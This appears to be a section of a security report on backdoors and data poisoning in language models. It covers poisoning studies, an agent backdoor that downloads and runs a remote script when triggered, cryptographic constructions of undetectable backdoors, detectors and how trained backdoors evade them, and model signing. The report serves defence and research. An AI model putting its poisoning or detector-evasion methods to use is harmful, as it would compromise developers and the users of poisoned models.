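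Ordinary software defences can block both attacks. If the publisher of a list includes a hash of each picture, users can tell when a picture has changed, and six of the datasets added such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have reviewed them, much as a cautious company waits a day before installing a new release. The expired-domain attack also comes from ordinary software, where attackers had already bought lapsed domains from which other websites still loaded code. By this report's test, these two attacks differ from earlier ones only in scale.

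Hash checks can reject a lot of harmless data. By August 2022, about 183 million of the images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals. The researchers found nothing malicious in the sites they sampled, but a strict check would have rejected nearly half of the dataset. Hashes also don't protect against text that was already malicious when the publisher first collected it, such as a poisoned comment.

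### How 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training set, and a typical experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. That made large models look safe, because even a tiny share of their training data is a huge amount of text.

A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. By that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters would be trained on about 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that data would have to supply 260 million tokens.

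Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far less poisoned data was enough. The team, from institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of clean text.

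Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. They scored the attack by measuring how unpredictable the model's output became when they added the trigger to a prompt.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. At the same average length, a 0.1% share would have required about 155,000 documents.

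The number of poisoned documents an attack needs may stay constant because clean text dilutes the poison but almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct the association. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues don't claim to have settled the explanation.

The researchers also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to teach it another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

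The team also poisoned fine-tuning data, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved the same way. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests and performed about as well as before on standard tests. It is less clear how an outsider would tamper with a company's fine-tuning data, though Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy such data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

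The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment taught models only to produce gibberish in response to one rare phrase. Some accounts describe the finding too broadly. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, on the news site Centrum.cz, says that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Gibberish may also be unusually easy to remove. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed this kind of poison, while about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose kept their meaning.

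### From words to commands

A year after Souly and colleagues' study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison in pre-training data could survive the rest of training and make an agent do something harmful. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that works by typing commands into a terminal, using three further rounds of training on clean data: example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice tasks that a program could mark automatically.

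The backdoor was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The model only has to memorise one line. The attacker can change the script at any time, so a developer who trained the model months earlier has no control over what the command does.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such paths would occur naturally on the company's own machines, so the attacker would not need to plant the trigger. SUNBURST reported the victim's domain name so that its operators could choose whom to attack, but with a file-path trigger, attackers could choose their target in advance.

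Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the rule in technical prose. One of these, written as a programmer's note about a routine fix, mentioned that a step at a certain path now ran the command. Hu and colleagues used a language model to generate such documents on thousands of topics and in 50 styles.

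The plain statements worked much better. The 4-billion-parameter agent trained on them produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger, against 3.2% when trained on the imitation conversations. With the punctuation trigger, the figures were 10.5% and zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on real conversations easily overwrites the habit taught by an imitated conversation but never contradicts a stated rule, which the agent learns as something like a belief.

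Before fine-tuning, the models rarely produced the command because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. The first round of clean training taught them the format, and the backdoor appeared at the same time. The next two rounds hardly changed the success rate for the file path. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks.

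To get the 92.7%, Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. They argue that this is fair because a real agent would meet the trigger many times. But a score that high is possible even if only about 8% of single attempts succeed.

The strong results also required about half a million poisoned documents. With only 2,500, the punctuation trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents reached only 0.8%. Some effect seems to remain at these lower numbers, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers did not test the more successful file-path trigger with so few poisoned documents.

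Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison. They planted short, trigger-free questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, a poisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean one. Clean fine-tuning reduced this gap from 19 points to less than 3. In a model one-twentieth of the size, it reduced the gap only from 18.6 points to 7.4.

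The two results may not conflict. Graf and colleagues used only 40 questions and answers in each experiment, repeated many times, while the poison in Hu and colleagues' study was extremely varied. Ordinary fine-tuning is also more likely to disturb a general preference than a response to a phrase that never appears in the fine-tuning data. But neither team trained a model close to the size of a commercial one, so whether either trend holds at that size is a guess.

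### When a fixed number is enough

It would be useful to have a theory of when a fixed number of documents is enough and when an attacker needs a share of the whole. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, supply part of one. They studied general damage, with no trigger at all. If a share ε of the training text is corrupt, how much worse does the model become at predicting clean text? In their own training runs the damage Δ roughly followed a power law:

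Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. Surprisingly, a was not a whole number. A well-trained model's weights are at a minimum of the training loss, where the loss is nearly flat and any small change makes the model slightly worse. If a little poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, the damage should therefore grow with ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training objective varies smoothly with ε, so a fractional exponent means that something in the process is not smooth.

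They suggest that the cause is rare examples that carry a lot of information. A learner can protect itself by limiting the influence of any extreme example, but this also discards some of the information in genuine ones. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, which produces a fractional exponent. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q+2) when the model's size grows in step with the data, and 2−2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.3. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then reduce the damage about 4-fold in the first case and about 22-fold in the second, compared with the 100-fold reduction predicted by the smooth theory.

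Halder and colleagues tested no backdoors and poisoned a larger share of the data than an attacker normally could, so their theory does not explain Souly and colleagues' result. It does suggest a limit to that result, since general damage depends on the share of poisoned data and adding clean text therefore protects the model. A response to a rare trigger seems to depend on the number of poisoned examples, so clean text helps much less against it.

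Even with a trigger, the number of poisoned documents needed probably depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, so 250 may not be enough for every behaviour. Three of these experiments each used about half a million tokens of poisoned text. In Souly and colleagues' study, that was enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model reliably produce gibberish before any fine-tuning. In Graf and colleagues' study, it moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference by 11 points before fine-tuning and about 2 points after. In Hu and colleagues' study, it produced the 1.4% success rate with the malicious command. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results don't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

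### Attempts outside the laboratory

All of these were experiments by researchers on their own models. Carlini and colleagues searched for addresses that had changed both owner and pictures, a possible sign that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They found one such domain in the dataset they could check most thoroughly, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. This is weak evidence that nobody has poisoned a model, because a backdoor with a rare trigger is not noticeable in normal use.

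The best-known real attempt to influence models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, noticed that the sites were almost unusable for human readers and suggested that they were really aimed at software. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production of false stories to change the output of language models. The project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* puts the network's output at more than 3 million articles a year.

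Leaked documents show that another Russian operation, the Western-sanctioned Social Design Agency, also aimed to get its material into AI training data. Its plans included imitations of Wikipedia and reference sites designed for AI companies to scrape, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*. The documents do not show that any model learned from these sites.

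NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in more than 33% of cases, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources, but a model that cites an article has usually found it through a web search, which it would do even if its training data contained no propaganda.

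Later studies also point to search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's centre on strategic communications, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around the 2026 Latvian election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these hostile citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise before the election, so the study attributes the problem mainly to how the assistants choose sources. Centrum.cz reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries, although the network had published more than 800,000 articles in German.

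Models are more likely to repeat propaganda on subjects that few other sources cover. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on such subjects. GDI also says that these claims reach the models through search and retrieval, and notes that search engines have always had this weakness.

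None of these studies separates what a model learned in training from what it looked up, so they can't rule out that Pravda's articles have affected the weights as well. Researchers could test this by asking models the same questions with web search switched off, and by comparing models trained before and after the network grew. The network produces enough text to matter. At its reported rate, it takes about two months to publish half a million articles, the number of documents in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack. But its articles would have to get past the filters. General propaganda also has no trigger, and judging by Graf and colleagues' results, fine-tuning would probably weaken its effect.

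### What is new about poisoned data

Data poisoning lets an attacker begin a supply-chain attack without permission to change any code. Jia Tan spent fourteen months gaining that permission for XZ. Someone who posts a comment on a website doesn't need it, and the developer who later trains a model on the comment will never know who wrote it. Ordinary software doesn't normally let strangers shape what it does, although spam filters also learned from them. Easier access alone would make data poisoning different only in scale from earlier supply-chain attacks.

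A developer can remove some of this access with familiar measures. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from pages before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. A developer could also refuse all text from unvetted sources, as a cautious company refuses unvetted code. That would work, but it would exclude a huge share of the available training data, since Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3.

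Poisoned training data differs in kind from malicious source code in how well review can detect it. A careful reader can work out what a piece of source code will do, but cannot reliably predict what a model will do after training on a given document together with billions of others. A reviewer would spot Souly and colleagues' gibberish at once, if anyone had time to read the whole training set. But one of Hu and colleagues' technical notes could easily pass, because many honest web pages also tell readers to download a script and run it. There may not even be a telltale document. Souly and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model to give a chosen response to a chosen prompt, although neither appeared anywhere in its training data, so reading every document in full would not have revealed the attack.

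## Whether a backdoor in a model can be found

If a developer misses poisoned training data, the finished model still has to pass any checks its users apply. With ordinary software, those checks can include reading the program's code. Suppose a login program contains a line that admits anyone who types a certain secret word. Testers would have to guess the word, but anyone who reads that line learns both the word and what it does.

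A model's weights are numbers, with no line of code that a reviewer could identify as a backdoor. The model turns its input into lists of numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and turns the final numbers into an answer. Because each weight helps process very different inputs and a single behaviour usually depends on many weights, people who want to know what a model will do have to run it on many inputs or try to interpret the numbers inside it.

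Interpreting a backdoor is hard even for someone who knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into simpler patterns. Some patterns distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped the switch.

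Testing can miss a backdoor, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a classifier of US street signs that did well on ordinary pictures but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. A customer who tested the classifier on new, ordinary pictures would have found nothing wrong, because none of them showed the sticker. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) treats BadNets as the start of research on backdoor attacks, though *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a Trojan in a neural network in 2013.

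### Backdoors that no test can find

A tester who happened to think of stickers might have found the BadNets trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can remove even that chance. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The attacker is that company, which controls every step of making the model and secretly plans to sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

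Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Efficient means, roughly, that the running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Black-box undetectability concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and look at the answers. White-box undetectability concerns a tester who also has every weight. In both cases, any efficient tester A must be almost equally likely to raise the alarm over either model:

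|Pr[A flags the backdoored model] − Pr[A flags the honest model]| ≤ a negligible amount

Here "negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows, where n sets the strength of the cryptography.

The black-box construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign software:

1. The trainer makes an honest model and a pair of keys. The secret key creates signatures, and the public key checks them.
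2. The trainer adds a component that runs alongside the honest model and checks signatures. A neural network can compute any such logical check, so the result is still a neural network.
3. The combined model reads each input as some main content, one bit for the desired answer, and a possible signature. If the signature is valid for the content and the bit, the model gives the desired answer. Otherwise it gives the honest model's answer.
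4. To get a loan approved, the attacker sets the bit to "approve", signs the application with the secret key, and writes the signature into details that nobody looks at closely, such as the last digits of the amounts.

A tester sees a difference between the backdoored model and the clean one only after submitting an input with a valid signature. Producing such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature, which signature schemes are designed to make infeasible. Anyone who could efficiently find the backdoor by testing could therefore also forge signatures.

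Goldwasser and colleagues calculate the exact odds for a simpler version that uses a secret pattern of n bits instead of the signature. Each bit of a given input's pattern matches the secret one by chance with probability 1/2, so the input opens the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 128 bits, that is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A tester who tried a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years to try that many.

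In the simpler version, anyone who reads the network can find the secret pattern in it. With signatures, the network contains only the public key, so even someone with all the weights can't find an input on which the two models differ. That person might still notice the component that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. Their proof that the backdoor is undetectable therefore applies only to testers who can query the model but not inspect it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for an image classifier, in which checking the signature takes a lot of extra computation.

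### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has the weights, but only for much simpler models. Their main example has a single hidden layer and answers yes or no according to the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input. The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never adjusts them. Training sets only the wᵢ.

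A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers, s, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then adds that amount inside the brackets of every term. The cosine repeats at every whole number, so only the extra half matters, and it flips the sign of each term. The sum therefore changes sign too, and a rejected loan becomes an approved one.

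Telling these doctored gᵢ from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Having the training data doesn't help the tester, because the trainer needs to tamper only with the random number generator. The trainer can still use the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and prove it.

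This backdoor is weaker than it looks. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover s by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that even without s, an outsider can alter inputs to fool this model at least as effectively as the attacker can.

Bogdanov and colleagues' construction gives the attacker an advantage and covers networks with many layers. The first layer must compress the input with random weights that training never changes. The remaining layers must neither exaggerate nor erase small differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The attacker, who trains the model, tampers only with the randomness of the first layer. Adding a secret list of numbers to an input then leaves the output almost unchanged, so the model treats two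 different inputs as nearly the same. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the chance of telling the tampered model from an honest one is at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors, however much computing power the tester has.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) instead assume that honest companies obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can understand how they work. An obfuscated model with a backdoor then looks like an obfuscated model without one. They extend the idea to language models by hiding the backdoor's trigger in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the kind of obfuscation they need is still impractical.

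| Proof | Models covered | What the tester has | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Answers only | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that the trainer obfuscates | All weights | Strong obfuscation exists |
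| Bogdanov and colleagues | Many layers, under the three conditions above | All weights | None for hiding the backdoor; standard cryptography for its usefulness |

None of the white-box proofs discussed here applies to large language models as companies train them today. The closest construction is probably from 2024, when Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor from cryptographic functions in the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An outsider with the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that this falls short of full white-box undetectability, so a tester might still detect that a backdoor is there.

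### Attackers who control only data

These proofs all assume an attacker who trains the model or edits its weights, which someone who posts poisoned comments on websites can't do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples can't get the same cryptographic protection.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker supplies training examples that pair triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with normal ones. If the attack works, the trained model responds maliciously to new triggers and normally to everything else. Its response to an input then shows whether the input satisfies V, so the model has in effect learned V. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn V too. If V were too hard for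 the defender to learn, the attacker's training would also have failed to learn it, and the backdoor would not work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

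With 10,000 triggers in training, the attacker's models applied the easy rule correctly to 86–94% of new lists, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85–93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models scored 82–87% on the training examples because they had partly memorised them, but they had not learned the rule. Kaneko also tried three published backdoors whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy was again close to the attacker's.

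The impossibility proofs therefore don't apply to attackers who control only data. Goldwasser and colleagues had suspected this, because existing statistical methods could already detect some poisoned examples. But Kaneko's proof helps defenders only once they have examples of triggers. It doesn't show how to discover that a model has a backdoor.

Hu and colleagues' trigger was a string of ten punctuation marks. A defender who had examples of it would learn the rule almost at once. But if the attacker drew the marks from the 32 on a standard keyboard, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible strings, so a tester without examples would have little hope of guessing the right one, even though the trigger uses no cryptography.

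Kaneko tested a defender who started without examples, using a method called Piccolo that searches a suspect model for text likely to set off a backdoor. Piccolo supplied good enough examples when the trigger was a single string or a combination of two. Combinations of three to eight took more examples, and for combinations of ten, most attempts had not succeeded by the limit of 10,000. Kaneko gave the search the response that the backdoor produced, which a real defender might not know.

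The proof also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised for a secret key, and it might not cover documents that state a rule in prose, like those in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack. The second gap probably matters little, because a model would have to learn to carry out a cryptographic check just by reading about it, and none of these studies shows that happening.

### Ordinary software is hard to verify too

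Those who view AI as software can reply that nobody can fully verify an ordinary program either. Rescorla agrees that a customer can't practically inspect a model's weights for malicious design, but adds that the same is true of other software. Closed-source vendors don't let customers see their source code, and open-source code is very hard to verify. Thompson's compiler makes the problem worse, because even a perfect review of the source code would miss a backdoor that exists only in the binary.

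It is also mathematically impossible to build a checker that can always tell whether a program would ever delete a user's files. If such a checker existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the checker on itself, deletes the files if the checker reports that it never will, and leaves them alone otherwise. Either way, the checker's report would be wrong. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a general version of this result, covering every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

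The signature backdoor isn't specific to AI either. Any program can contain a signature check. The XZ backdoor used one to run a hidden command only if the attacker's key had signed it, and nobody could have found it by trying login keys at random. The fact that black-box testing can't detect a backdoor in a model is therefore no evidence of a difference in kind.

The reply is right that certainty is unavailable for both, but the mathematical limit, Rice's theorem, applies more directly to ordinary programs than to models. A language model with limited input and output always finishes, so in principle someone could settle every question about its behavior by trying every input, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. People still review ordinary programs successfully despite Rice's theorem, because a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program and can reject code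 that isn't clear.

A software project that wanted to avoid another backdoor like the one in XZ could refuse test files that nobody can read, or require the script that generates them. It could also reject deliberately unreadable code just because it is unreadable. Applying the same rule to model weights would rule out every large language model, because nobody can read their weights in this way.

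Code is also easier to check than weights because a reviewer can read just the lines an update changed, whereas fine-tuning can change almost every weight slightly. An analyst can also investigate suspicious behavior in code, as Freund did when he traced slow logins to XZ. If a model gives one strange answer, its developer has no comparable way to trace the answer to a cause and work out what else the model will do.

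Wheeler's double-compilation check on compilers also depends on readable source code. It lets people trust a binary as much as they trust its source, but someone still has to read that source.

The nearest equivalent for a model would be to retrain it independently on the same data and compare the weights. This would be extremely expensive, and a match would show only that the weights came from that data and training process, not how the model behaves. Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature model is an extreme case, because repeating the training with the attacker's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor.

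By this report's test, a backdoor trained into weights differs in kind from one in readable code, because full review and double compilation can expose a backdoor in code but not in weights. Rescorla's point still describes the customer's position well, since a company that runs closed-source software without reviewing it is hardly better off than one that runs an unexamined model. The difference is greater for the maker. SolarWinds' engineers had Orion's source code and could have compared it with what they shipped. A model's developer has all the weights and data but still can't determine what the model will do by reading them.

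### How well detectors work

Researchers have built tools to detect backdoors in models, which could reduce the risk even if ordinary review doesn't work. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop such tools. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and never see the training data.

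*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to finding a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with. It performs much worse on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme's competitions. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

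The programme also found that honestly trained models can have weaknesses that work like backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass, for instance, may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut, and a detector can't easily distinguish it from a planted backdoor.

In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues published a trigger-inversion scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack. Language models tend to memorise unusual training examples, so the scanner has a suspect model produce text freely and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then ranks them by how they affect the model's answers and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word matters.

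*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) analyzes a model's weights to find the trigger. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of a fine-tuned one, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on that token. These scores are nearly useless on their own, because all fine-tuned versions of a model change in similar ways. Khilar compares each token's score with its average over several clean fine-tuned versions and picks the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

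Some detectors monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and flag when a backdoor is about to take effect. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method that compares the meaning of a model's answers with the answers expected from a normal model.

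| Detector | Tested on | Result | False alarms | What the defender knew or had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-in-the-Haystack, as described in *Compositional Threat Analysis* | Models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models | 0 of 13 clean models | Not the trigger, but the method suits backdoors with a fixed output |
| Khilar | Two models with about 360 million parameters | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases | 0 of 6 clean models | Not told of a backdoor; had the base model and clean fine-tuned versions |
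| Probes, as described in *Compositional Threat Analysis* | Models that researchers had deliberately backdoored | Score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Not given separately | Not the trigger |
| *Semantic Drift Analysis* | One backdoored model | 92.5% accuracy | None | Tested on a single known backdoor |

The tests used too few clean models to give a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing 13 clean models in a row. Even a 1% rate would mean more than 30,000 false alarms across Hugging Face's 3.27 million public model repositories. Detectors that output a possible trigger are more useful here, because a defender can check an alarm by entering the trigger and seeing how the model responds.

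Detectors that only classify a model as clean or poisoned don't allow that check, and they seem to work poorly on larger models. Khilar cites work on adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Classifiers that used only an adapter's weights separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly in models with 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is again chance. Such classifiers also need examples of the kind of poisoning they should detect. One study used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model.

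Backdoors planted through training have less precise triggers than cryptographic backdoors do. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers, wherever they appeared in the prompt. A search may therefore reveal a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. But an attacker can train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

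Triggers that aren't fixed phrases are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Trigger-in-the-Haystack on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not itself have triggered the backdoor.

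An attacker who knows how a detector works can also train the model to evade it. Khilar tested this on his own method. One simulated attacker planted the backdoor without training the layers that the method reads, and filled those layers with random changes of normal size. The method failed on all eight of these models, while the backdoors worked every time. Another simulated attacker penalised the model during training whenever the trigger stood out in the method's score. This also defeated the method, without weakening the backdoor or making the model less accurate on ordinary questions. The trigger still ranked first in some of the individual places that the method measures, so a better way of combining those measurements might have found it. However, an attacker who knew of the improvement could add it to the penalty.

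## Proving where a model came from and repairing it after a compromise

An organisation that can't rely on detectors to confirm that a model is uncompromised can ask who made it and how. Publishers of ordinary software answer these questions with signatures and build records, and AI developers have started to adapt both. After an attack, defenders need the same records to find the affected models before they can repair or replace them.

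### What a signature on a model proves

A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, the settings and the vocabulary it uses to split text into tokens. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from OASIS Open's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to sign them together. The developer computes a hash of every file and signs a list of the hashes. A user checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

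A signed claim about a model is called an attestation, and CoSAI distinguishes three kinds:

- Integrity: these are the files that the signer released.
- Provenance: the signer made the model by a stated process from stated inputs.
- Properties: the model has some quality, such as a certain score on a test.

As with signed software, signing a claim about a model doesn't make the claim true. CoSAI accepts this and leaves users to decide which signers to trust. If users discover that a signer made a false claim, they can stop trusting that signer.

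Signatures protect well against a dishonest or hacked distributor. If someone replaced a developer's weights on Hugging Face, the hashes would no longer match the signed list. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. It also tells users to check the files just before loading them.

So far, all this works as it does for ordinary software, and it fails in the same way when the publisher is hacked or dishonest, as with SolarWinds and XZ. Claims about a model's properties are the least reassuring for security. CoSAI says that signing doesn't by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signed statement that a model passed a backdoor test is only as reliable as the test.

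### A compromised training cluster

Cesarano and Monperrus give an example in which every signature is valid and the model is still malicious. An attacker breaks into the machines an honest developer uses to train a model. Suppose the attacker's program inserts a few hundred poisoned passages into the training text as the machines read it. The developer's stored data and code stay clean. When training ends, the developer's own systems hash the weights, record which data and code the developer used, and sign the result.

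Later the developer becomes suspicious and retrains the model on clean machines. The new weights don't match the old ones, but two untampered training runs would also have produced different weights. The mismatch therefore isn't proof of tampering the way it would be for a program with a reproducible build.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In a common format with about 16 digits, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Different drivers and software versions also carry out the same operation slightly differently. Each training step builds on the last, so over millions of steps these discrepancies grow into noticeably different weights.

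Software developers have two widely used systems for recording how software was built. SLSA grades how well a build process resists tampering, and in-toto produces a signed record of each step. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that both only shift the need for trust to whoever signs the records, and that an attacker inside the training cluster can obtain valid records for a poisoned run.

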